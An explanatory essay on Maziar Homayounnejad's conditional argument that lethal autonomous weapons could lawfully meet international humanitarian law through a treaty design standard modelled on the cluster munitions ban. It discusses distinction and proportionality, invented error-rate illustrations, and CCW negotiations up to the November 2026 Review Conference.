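# Maziar Homayounnejad on whether lethal autonomous weapons can comply with targeting law

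## The targeting rules and Homayounnejad's conditional claim

Maziar Homayounnejad, a legal scholar, wrote about autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict as a doctoral researcher at King's College London. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lawyers, governments and campaigners disagree about whether armed forces could ever use one within international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Homayounnejad argues that lawyers can define the standards the law requires, though engineers may or may not be able to build a weapon that meets them. The standards would effectively ban any weapon that failed to meet them, but one that met them could be lawful.

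Homayounnejad's biographical note on the international-law blog Opinio Juris gives autonomous weapons as his primary subject and arms control and non-proliferation as a secondary one. His relevant writings are:

- *Ensuring Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems Comply with International Humanitarian Law* (2017), a paper from the Transnational Law Institute at King's College London.
- *Some Thoughts on Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (January 2018), an Opinio Juris post that draws on the part of the 2017 paper about weapons development.
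- *Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War* (19 March 2018), a second post there. It introduces a longer paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War*, and deals mainly with the danger that unexploded drones pose to civilians after the fighting.
- "Ensuring fully autonomous weapons systems comply with the rule of distinction in attack", his chapter in a book by Casey-Maslen, Homayounnejad and colleagues (2018), *Drones and other unmanned weapons systems under international law*, which Brill Nijhoff published on 16 August 2018.
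- *Precautions in (Autonomous) Attack: Mere Rules, or a Legal Principle?*, a guest essay for the Duke University blog Lawfire.

Homayounnejad gives a short version of the conditional argument in the January 2018 post, written soon after the United Nations held its first formal meeting of government experts on these weapons in November 2017.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's, which Heller (2023) also adopts. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Heller's examples include the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles an area and then attacks a target without human intervention. People choose the area and the target in advance, but they don't decide when the drone strikes.

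The American definition also includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, as long as the weapon can attack without waiting for that person. Others define the term differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous systems. The breadth of the definition matters for the legal dispute because a claim that no autonomous weapon can comply with the law covers every weapon the definition includes, even quite simple ones.

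In January 2018 Homayounnejad wrote that LAWS were "yet to be used in battle", but Heller has since listed offensive uses in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and by both sides in Ukraine. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, adds Gaza and Sudan. His argument about future weapons is therefore now relevant to weapons already in service.

### The rules in Additional Protocol I

IHL applies to autonomous weapons, so GIGA's claim that no binding international law governs their use is right only if it refers to a treaty written specially for them. Overcash (2024) quotes the UN's governmental experts as saying that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including autonomous ones. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, nobody in the policy debate disputes that autonomous weapons must comply with IHL, but participants disagree over how to interpret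 and apply some of its rules.

Most of those rules appear in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher describe IHL as a balance states have struck between winning wars and limiting the harm to people caught up in them. They take the legal question to be whether autonomous weapons comply with the norms that express that balance.

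Article 48 states the basic rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may be a military objective on the day an armoured column needs it but not a week later, even though it looks the same. This is one reason why recognising a target and establishing that it is lawful are separate tasks.

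Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

The same article contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the law judges an attacker on what a person in that position could have expected beforehand. The rule permits some unintended civilian deaths. *From Protecting Lives to Protecting States* (2019) discusses this permission alongside the freedom to use lethal force as a first resort, which the law allows only in armed conflict.

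Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt must presume that the enemy is not using a normally civilian object, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military purposes. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. State practice on civilian status has also diverged, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt*. A soldier can apply these rules without a numerical threshold, but a programmer has to choose the confidence level at which a weapon holds its fire.

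Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and they must choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, call off attacks that prove unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit.

Finally, Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine before any battle whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

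### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

The phrase "some or all circumstances" reflects a distinction, central to much of the debate, between weapons that are unlawful by nature and lawful weapons that are used unlawfully. Lawyers often cite the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War as an example of the first kind, because its crews could not aim it at anything much smaller than a city. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it has used it unlawfully.

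An autonomous weapon that could recognise warships on open water and nothing else would be useless and dangerous in a town, but it would not be indiscriminate by nature, since a navy could direct it at a specific military objective in the setting its makers intended. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues more generally that distinction regulates the use of weapons, so it can limit when, where and how armed forces deploy autonomous ones but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future types.

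The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argues that some autonomous weapons may nevertheless be indiscriminate by nature. Its example is a weapon that functions opaquely, for instance because machine learning allows its behaviour to change after activation. The ICRC reasons that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what such a weapon will do, they do not control its effects. This argument does not apply to a system whose software stays fixed after testing and whose behaviour its users can predict.

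The same reading applies to GIGA's allegation that weapons now in service in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban environments, in breach of Articles 48 and 51. If the factual claim is right, it is strong evidence that these weapons are being used unlawfully in cities, but it would not by itself establish that they are unlawful in a desert or at sea.

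An Article 36 reviewer who examines a rifle can leave distinction to the soldier who will fire it. But when an autonomous weapon carries out part of the targeting, some questions about use become questions about design. A recent book on legal review, described in ESIL's *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, therefore proposes that reviewers consider the targeting rules that apply to the autonomous function, as well as the law on weapons. Homayounnejad's proposal has a similar starting point, since he wants to turn targeting law into requirements for the machine.

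### Two meanings of "the weapon complies"

The literature is also ambiguous about what it means for an autonomous weapon to comply with IHL. It may mean that the machine applies the rules itself by distinguishing combatants from civilians, weighing expected harm against military advantage and holding fire in case of doubt. Or it may mean that the people who use the machine meet their own legal duties through it.

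Whether a commander complies with targeting law does not depend only on whether the weapon can recognise civilians. A commander who has good grounds to believe that only enemy warships will enter a stretch of sea in the next hour may well comply with the law by sending a weapon there that attacks anything with a warship's radar signature, even though the weapon has no representation of a civilian. But a commander who releases a weapon with excellent recognition software over a town without checking who is there has neglected the duty to take precautions, even if the weapon happens to hit only soldiers.

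Much of the legal writing favours the view that people, rather than weapons, comply with the targeting rules. The ICRC insists that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine process. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (2018) likewise assigns the assessments under the targeting rules to the discretion of the reasonable military commander. In a book chapter announced by the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, the author argues that the proper subject is the conduct of the forces that deploy the weapons, and warns that asking whether the weapons themselves can comply treats machines as persons and risks blurring existing norms. *Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how existing law can regulate the technology, expressly leaves aside whether future weapons could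 make the judgements that IHL requires of humans, which it classes as a more technical and speculative question.

How much people still decide is disputed. The ICRC stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and may not even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. By contrast, Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, draws on military doctrine, which treats selection as a process of several stages in which planners narrow a pool of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria. On that account, people have already done part of the selecting before a genuinely autonomous weapon is launched.

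Homayounnejad's language mostly fits the reading on which the machine itself complies with the law. He writes of standards that "autonomous technologies must reach", and of technologies that perform to them. But he also gives people duties. His proposals include shut-off capabilities and a return to remote piloting where appropriate, and he suggests that states should have a duty to do everything feasible to gauge a weapon's humanitarian effects and to stop deploying it if there is clear evidence of harm. The fairest interpretation is that he makes the machine's performance a condition of lawful use but leaves the law's obligations with states and their forces.

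### The argument in four premises

Homayounnejad's reasoning in the January 2018 post comes down to four premises:

1. Lawyers can state what IHL demands of an autonomous weapon as legal and humanitarian standards, and leave programmers and engineers to try to build systems that reach them.
2. Technology may come to meet those standards.
3. If the state of technology falls short, the result is a de facto ban.
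4. If and when the technology can perform to the standards, the weapons are potentially lawful.

Homayounnejad's argument depends mostly on the claim that lawyers can state the standards. He would write them into a treaty modelled on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and he names some of the risks they should address, including "distinction failure" and "insufficient civilian risk mitigation". Parts of targeting law suit this approach. A treaty could, for example, set a maximum rate at which a sensor mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. "Excessive" civilian harm is harder to specify because the Protocol provides no common unit for lives and military advantage. A critic can accept the rest of the argument and still deny that anyone could write that standard.

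Homayounnejad supports the premise about technology by pointing to the pace of progress. Neural networks had beaten humans at poker and Go, and a genetic algorithm, a program that improves by repeated variation and selection, had defeated a human fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight. These results support the modest claim that confident predictions of what machines cannot do had often proved wrong. They have little bearing on targeting law, because poker and Go have fixed rules and an undisputed winner, while a person's status in a war zone is often in doubt. Homayounnejad grants that AI still had significant weaknesses and that further progress "may or may not resolve these shortcomings".

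The de facto ban depends on states adopting the standards. Existing law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but a weapon such as the imaginary warship-hunter can perform poorly in many settings without falling under that prohibition. A treaty of the kind Homayounnejad proposes could go further than existing law, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

The word "potentially" matters in the last premise because someone can still use a weapon that passes every technical test to attack a hospital. Meeting the design standard could therefore make a weapon lawful to possess and field without making any particular attack lawful.

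Homayounnejad's four premises do not commit him to a forecast about whether autonomous weapons will comply with targeting law. All four would hold even if no autonomous weapon ever met his standards, in which case those standards would ban every one. The opposing claim is that compliance is impossible because automated systems would never match distinctly human abilities at certain tasks. Human Rights Watch has made this argument about human abilities mainly in relation to the right to life.

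## A treaty standard for design, modelled on the ban on cluster munitions

Homayounnejad proposed a design standard because he thought the usual way of regulating weapons would not solve two problems he saw in the UN talks. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. After three informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, the treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which first met in November 2017.

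States came to that meeting deeply divided. Homayounnejad, following the scholar Denise Garcia, describes three camps. China, Russia and the United States opposed a ban or any specific regulation in the near term. A mostly European group wanted a political agreement based on the ideas of autonomy and human control. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large and varied group of states, leaned towards a ban or at least a moratorium. But Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, lists China among the supporters of a ban, and counts 22 countries that had called for one by 16 November 2017. Both accounts have the United States and Russia opposing a ban, and Homayounnejad found it hard to imagine a binding solution any time soon.

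The technology was also changing quickly, while treaties take years to negotiate and ratify. Homayounnejad thought a text tied to particular technologies would probably be obsolete by the time states ratified it. In their report on the 2017 meeting, the experts acknowledged that the technology was still changing and gave this as one reason for continuing the talks into 2018.

### How Article 2(2)(c) works

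His solution comes from the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. A cluster munition is a container that releases many small explosive submunitions. They can strike civilians across a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people long afterwards. Article 1 bans these weapons outright. Article 2 defines them, and Article 2(2)(c) leaves out of the definition any munition that has five characteristics in order to "avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The five are:

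1. The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each submunition has a design that enables it to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable by exhausting an essential component such as its battery.

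A munition must have all five features to be exempt from the ban. One with nine submunitions of five kilograms each that lack only the self-deactivating feature is still a banned cluster munition.

Homayounnejad is most interested in the opening clause, which names the two harms. The clause justifies the exemption, because states' reason for the ban doesn't apply to a weapon that avoids those harms. It also lets states check whether the five criteria work. If munitions that met all five still left fields full of unexploded submunitions, states could conclude that the criteria were inadequate. He calls this link between the definition and the harm "an important legal innovation".

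### The transfer to autonomous weapons

A treaty on the same pattern would start with a broad ban on autonomous weapons and then exempt those that met its standard. Homayounnejad would begin the exemption as Article 2(2)(c) begins, with a statement of humanitarian risks, such as indiscriminate attack. Specific technical criteria would follow, most of them setting minimum sensing, processing and computing capabilities. Others would govern programming, for example by requiring conservative use of lethal force, or cover the shut-off and the return to remote piloting.

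States would then regularly compare the criteria with the stated risks. If weapons that met the criteria still caused the harms, a meeting of the states parties or a review conference could amend the criteria based on evidence. Homayounnejad would also have states raise the criteria as technology improved, even if the existing ones already met the humanitarian standard. The duty to monitor a weapon's effects and halt harmful deployments would apply between reviews, and the weapon's own sensors would supply some of the evidence.

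Under this structure, a state's weapon is prohibited unless it meets the criteria for exemption. If no engineer can meet those criteria, the standard amounts to a ban. Homayounnejad hoped this would reassure supporters of a ban while giving reluctant states a chance to show which technologies were consistent with humanitarian standards.

An imaginary drone called the Teasel illustrates the scheme. It circles over an area and dives on armoured vehicles. All figures here are invented. Suppose the treaty lists mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles as a risk and requires a camera and a radar that must agree before the drone attacks, an error rate below one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, and a working shut-off. The first version of the Teasel has only a camera and mistakes four in every 1,000 civilian trucks for armour, so it is banned however carefully a commander proposes to use it.

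The second Teasel has both sensors and a shut-off, and makes no mistakes in 3,000 test encounters with civilian vehicles. That is roughly the number of error-free trials a tester needs to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. The drone now qualifies for the exemption. Two years later, farmers in a war zone weld steel plates to their trucks for protection, and Teasels destroy six of the trucks. Once the state has clear evidence of this, it must stop deploying the drone. The states parties can then add plated trucks to the required tests.

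### Rules about machines and rules about people

Homayounnejad reports that Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, wanted negotiators to focus on humans, the one constant in war, rather than on technology. In his view, they should suppose that machines could perform every task in targeting, then ask which decisions would still require human judgement, and why. A treaty built on the answer would not need rewriting whenever sensors improved. Several delegations made similar suggestions in November 2017, and Article 36, a London campaign group, had earlier proposed a version under the name "meaningful human control".

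In a Twitter discussion that Homayounnejad summarises, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that a robust regime should combine technology-specific and technology-neutral rules, so that it could deal with both known and unknown problems. Negotiators who considered only technology-neutral questions would lose the chance to fix specific defects they already knew about.

Homayounnejad's scheme has the mixture Crootof recommends, because the statement of risks can stay the same while states revise the technical criteria underneath it as technology changes. The scheme does much less to address Scharre's question, which for the Teasel would be whether a person should decide to attack each vehicle even if the drone never made a mistake. The stated risks concern harm to civilians, and the scheme involves people mainly through the shut-off and the return to remote piloting. Someone who answered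 yes to Scharre's question could not express that view as an error rate and would have to add a separate rule about human decisions.

### Where the analogy with cluster munitions weakens

An inspector can count submunitions and weigh one, and the results do not depend on where or when this is done. The performance of targeting software, however, depends on what it encounters. If the second Teasel's true error rate is one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, the expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.02 on a desert road where it encounters 20 such vehicles, and two in a city where it encounters 2,000. The error rate itself may also change with weather, camouflage or, as in the illustration, steel plates on farm trucks.

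The cluster munitions convention is a partial precedent for regulating machine targeting, since its third criterion requires a submunition that can itself detect and engage a target. But that criterion sets no maximum error rate. The drafters could rely on a design feature because the other four criteria limit the number of submunitions and govern what happens to the duds. Inspectors could check minimum requirements for sensors and processors just as easily, but would learn little about how the software uses the data. A criterion for the software would also have to specify the tests, including the terrain, the kinds of civilian objects and the enemy's attempts at deception.

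Periodic review is the best reply available within Homayounnejad's scheme. It lets states learn from conditions that the testers missed, and the duty to stop deployments means they don't have to wait for the next conference. But both depend on evidence from use, so in the illustration the treaty protects only the drivers of trucks that come after the first six.

The evidence may also be poor. Homayounnejad suggests using onboard sensors to gauge humanitarian effects, but a Teasel that misread a farm truck as an armoured vehicle would probably log the strike as a success. Someone would have to check the wreckage or compare the log with another source, which may be impossible in territory the enemy holds. A state at war also has reasons not to publicise its mistakes. Review can therefore reduce repeated harm where states investigate honestly, but preventing the first case requires good testing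 before deployment. Restricting a weapon to the conditions in which its makers tested it would also help, but the standard would then cover use as well as design.

### Unexploded drones

In March 2018 Homayounnejad applied the same method to a more physical danger, drone swarms. Thirteen makeshift drones carrying explosives had attacked a Russian air base and a nearby naval base that January. Russia's defence ministry said its forces had shot down seven and electronically intercepted the other six. Homayounnejad did not consider this a true swarm, because the drones appeared to operate independently, but he expected armed forces to develop drones that coordinated their attacks.

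A swarm works by overwhelming the defences so that a few drones get through. The defenders shoot down many of the others, and any that fail to explode stay on the ground as explosive remnants of war. Larger swarms may lead to stronger defences and then to still larger swarms, with more wreckage each time. Small drones can also look a lot like toy aeroplanes, so children may pick them up.

The CCW's Protocol V already requires whoever controls a territory to clear it of explosive remnants after the fighting, and requires the forces that used the munitions to record what they used and share the information. It also encourages states to make munitions more reliable. Phrases such as "where feasible" qualify almost all of these duties, and Homayounnejad worries that states acting in bad faith could exploit this wording. But he argues that drones with satellite positioning, cameras and radio links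 can do much of the recording themselves, which makes it harder for a state to argue that record-keeping was impracticable.

Some of these features cost money, so he thinks the law may have to require them. He argues that Article 2(2)(c) and the CCW's Amended Protocol II on mines and booby traps together offer a possible basis for requiring self-destruction, self-deactivation, onboard diagnostics and parts that clearance teams can detect. The analogy is much closer here than for targeting software, because an unexploded drone poses nearly the same danger as an unexploded submunition and engineers can measure how often the safety features fail. They would need to test damaged drones, though, since gunfire that brings one down may also destroy its self-destruction mechanism.

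### The CCW text after November 2026

Diplomacy since 2018 has largely borne out Homayounnejad's pessimism about a quick binding agreement. In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and support had grown to more than 70 a year later.

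The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed elements at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They characterise lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that IHL applies, require control and human judgement, and address accountability. They also list measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, on the basis that people must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects. These measures come closest to Homayounnejad's technical requirements. But the summary contains no equivalent of his central mechanism, a general ban that exempts weapons meeting set criteria.

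The characterisation also differs from Article 2(2)(c), which depends on what a munition's designers built it to avoid. In a session transcribed by the United Nations before the report's adoption, the chair explained that the characterisation depends on a system's capability, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished a category of targets, within which the system itself selects objects, from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves. A Teasel that searches for any armoured vehicle in a valley would clearly fall within the characterisation, but one that its operators sent against a particular tank formation might not.

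Aurel Sari raises a further difficulty in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The adopted wording requires only that the components operate together. Sari points out that in a military network one sensor may find a target, a separate computer may validate it and any of several weapons may attack it, in combinations that change with the circumstances. This also complicates Homayounnejad's scheme, because a tester needs to know which combination of components must meet the standard.

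States also disagree about what the September text adds to existing law. In the same session, Türkiye put on record that the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect obligations each state already has. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

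The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and ended with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The agreement does not settle whether the new rules will be binding. Løvold's (2026) critical account of the conference, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and the final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

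The deleted phrase matters for Homayounnejad's scheme, which needs a prohibition before it can exempt anything. The new mandate doesn't exclude a prohibition, but all 128 parties would have to agree to it. If the same consensus rule governed later amendments, a state could block a stricter criterion that its weapon was about to fail, and periodic review would lose much of its value.

Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. The cluster munitions convention came about that way after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. It allows a two-thirds majority to adopt amendments, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

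## Distinction and proportionality: what a machine would have to do

States that negotiate a standard for autonomous weapons will have to turn distinction and proportionality into requirements engineers can test. Homayounnejad's January 2018 post helps them more with distinction. Two of the risks he wants a treaty to name, indiscriminate attack and distinction failure, concern whether a weapon hits lawful targets. A third, "insufficient civilian risk mitigation", is broad enough to include excessive harm to civilians, but the post never mentions proportionality by name and proposes no way to measure whether harm is excessive.

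### Conservative use of lethal force

Homayounnejad also gives "conservative use of lethal force" as an example of a context-dependent programming requirement. He doesn't define the phrase, but it probably means that the weapon should fire only if it has strong evidence that a target is lawful, and that some settings require stronger evidence than others.

Requiring a minimum level of confidence before a weapon fired would put a number on the presumption of civilian status. If a treaty set that level at 99%, a 2% doubt would be enough to protect the target. The threshold would be meaningful only if the software's confidence were accurate, so that about 99 in every 100 targets it rated at 99% were lawful.

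The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines can be more cautious than soldiers, because a soldier who waits to be sure may die, while an army can replace a lost drone. The argument is good when only the drone is at risk, but weaker when the drone is guarding a patrol and a delay could get soldiers killed.

A cautious weapon would also spare some lawful targets. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war, describes a "conservative targeting program" that would treat everyone of uncertain status as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence of direct participation in hostilities. Lookouts, people who call in mortar fire by phone and people who carry supplies to combat units may all be participating directly, but a camera will often show nothing conclusive. The law doesn't oblige anyone to attack them, so a weapon that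 lets them go breaks no rule, though its owners may decide that it isn't worth using.

### The argument that compliance is impossible

Human Rights Watch made the best-known case against relying on such programs in its report *Losing Humanity* (2012). It argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the "ability to sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians", especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform. In one example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise that she is afraid and that the children are playing, but a weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two armed people.

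The argument has this form:

1. Lawful targeting requires judgements about context and about what people intend.
2. Machines cannot make those judgements.
3. The use of autonomous weapons is therefore unlawful.

The conclusion also assumes that the weapon itself must make these judgements in every attack. But a commander can sometimes make them beforehand, as in the earlier example of a stretch of sea that only enemy warships will enter. Most of the replies challenge this assumption. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, also challenges the premise about machines. He calls the claim that machines can never comply because they lack human understanding an "anthropocentric" critique, meaning one that objects to the weapons for not being human.

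Human Rights Watch later worded its claim more cautiously. In its 2016 report, which Wood quotes, it predicts "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" with distinction. If the difficulties are great but not insurmountable, testing must determine whether a particular weapon overcomes them, and Homayounnejad's conditional position already allows for that.

Elliot Winter's 2020 article on autonomous weapons and distinction separates observation, recognition and judgement. A weapon's sensors have to pick up an object, its software has to identify it, and someone or something has to judge whether it is a lawful target. A machine may be good at some of these tasks and bad at others. In the example of the mother, better cameras might reveal that the guns are toys, but they would help less in working out why she is running.

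### A tank, a civilian with a rifle and a soldier out of the fight

The impossibility argument is weakest for a tank formation in a remote desert. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a weapon used there needs little ability to tell civilians from fighters. The commander has already made most of the judgement by choosing the place. Wood similarly argues that when regular armies fight each other and the aim is to destroy equipment, distinction is often a simple matter of object recognition. A crew that climbs out to surrender complicates this, though he thinks engineers can deal with that.

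An attacker can infer much less from a rifle than from a tank, because in a failed state or a civil war, civilians may dress like fighters and carry the same guns. Wood replies that human soldiers can't tell them apart either until fighting starts. He concludes that both soldiers and machines should hold their fire until a person takes a direct part in hostilities, for example by aiming at friendly troops, which he thinks software can recognise.

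Under this reply, the weapon observes conduct instead of judging intentions, which works well when the conduct is clear. It works less well for a shepherd who swings round with a rifle at the sound of a drone, or a shopkeeper who fires at looters near a patrol. A soldier might shout a warning or ask a neighbour what is going on. A conservative weapon would have to hold its fire in both cases. That would protect the shepherd and the shopkeeper, but the patrol could not rely on the weapon against a real attacker who behaved the same way.

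Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that they abstain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. Wood stresses the word "clearly", which means that the person surrendering has to make the intention plain and the attacker doesn't have to guess it. Soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, aircraft waggle their wings and ships lower their flags. According to Wood, machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and some existing autonomous platforms already do. However, this depends on the sensor, since a missile that homes in on radio signals cannot detect a white flag.

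Wounded soldiers may be unable to give any signal. Article 41 protects those whom an attacker should recognise as unable to defend themselves because of their wounds. A wound alone is not enough, since an injured soldier may keep fighting. Wood argues that what an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available, a standard from the Hostages Case, a war crimes trial after the Second World War. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is helpless, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot and is not legally required to. Wood likewise argues that what the law requires of an autonomous weapon depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

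This would let an army weaken its legal obligations by buying weapons with poorer sensors. Wood answers that poor sensors limit where and when a commander may use the weapon, but he would still allow highly limited systems on some critical missions. Homayounnejad's proposal addresses the problem earlier, because minimum sensing requirements would keep the least capable weapons out of service.

### The same classifier in two places

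The Teasel illustration showed that the same error rate leads to more mistaken attacks where there are more civilian vehicles. The mix of vehicles also determines how much a commander can trust each identification. Suppose an army uses the same drone on a desert road and in a city. The drone's classifier, the software that sorts vehicles into military and civilian, detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones as military. The figures are invented.

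| | Desert road | City |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 90 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 10 | 990 |
| Military vehicles flagged, on average | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged, on average | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Civilian share of flagged vehicles | 0.2% | 68% |

The software is equally accurate in both places, but the city has so many civilian vehicles that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber the 95% of military vehicles it correctly flags. A flag is strong evidence that a vehicle is military on the desert road, but in the city a flagged vehicle is more likely to be civilian. A commander who let the drone attack there based only on a flag would be ignoring obvious doubt.

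More conservative programming reduces the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian. Suppose engineers raise the drone's confidence threshold so that it detects only 70% of military vehicles but wrongly flags just 0.1% of civilian ones. In the city, it would then flag seven military vehicles and about one civilian vehicle, so roughly 12% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. To reduce that share to 1% while still detecting 95% of the military vehicles, engineers would need a false-flag rate of about one in 10,000. A tester would need roughly 30,000 error-free encounters with civilian vehicles to be 95% confident of such a rate.

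A treaty could deal with this by limiting both the expected share of civilian vehicles among the targets and the error rate. To apply these limits, the commander would have to know roughly who is in the area. If a column of refugees drives onto the desert road, the figures for the road no longer apply.

Homayounnejad also thinks the setting matters. In his March 2018 post on drone swarms, he writes that attack swarms pose the greatest potential humanitarian risk, and that swarms designed for offensive attacks on land pose more risk than those designed for naval defence.

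Another danger is that errors may come in clusters that an average doesn't show, because drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Wood notes that some anti-tank weapons search for vehicles by their sound or the ground vibrations they cause, and may mistake heavy construction or farm machinery for armoured vehicles. A drone that wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles overall might flag every excavator on a building site.

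Error rates from combat would show how realistic such figures are, but armed forces rarely publish them. Most of what is known about weapons in service concerns easier targets. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and other aerial threats and automatically aims firearms at them. Wood says that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development are for destroying equipment. Some of their targets, such as incoming missiles, can only be hostile, while military aircraft fly much faster than airliners and carry electronic identification. Success against such targets is weak evidence of how a weapon would respond to armed people in a town.

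### Mistakes that a commander expects

A commander who knows a classifier's error rate can predict that it will misidentify some civilians as targets. Wood argues that using it may still be lawful. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside and a few dozen more in the office building next door. In his example, the centre is important enough for proportionality to allow up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the centre, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would kill every soldier, but it would also kill three to five civilians because it would mistake mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

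Wood argues that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense, while a weapon executes a process. This is his reply to the objection that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. In both cases the attacker has directed the weapon at the command centre, and a bomb is even less able than the drone to tell a cleaner from a soldier. Since attackers must also choose means that minimise civilian harm, he concludes that the law would require them to use the drone.

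The comparison is persuasive about the number of deaths, but it assumes that the two weapons achieve the same thing. The drone leaves the building and its equipment standing, so an attacker who needs to destroy them cannot choose the drone. Wood's account of what counts as the attack is also more convincing for a single building than for a whole town. If a drone searches a town for armed people, the attacker has not directed it at a command centre. The only specific targets are the people it selects, and the presumption of civilian status seems to apply to each of them. Wood himself warns that a weapon without limits on time and area could pose grave risks.

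### Estimating harm and judging it excessive

In the command-centre example, Wood stipulates that 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. In a real attack, someone has to estimate the likely harm to civilians and then decide whether it would be excessive. Machines are much better suited to the estimate than to the decision.

Armed forces already use a procedure called collateral damage estimation. Planners work out how far a weapon's blast and fragments could reach, identify the civilian buildings within that distance, and estimate how many people will be in them at the time of the strike. From this they calculate the expected casualties. If the number is too high, they can consider a smaller warhead, another angle of attack or a different hour, and calculate again.

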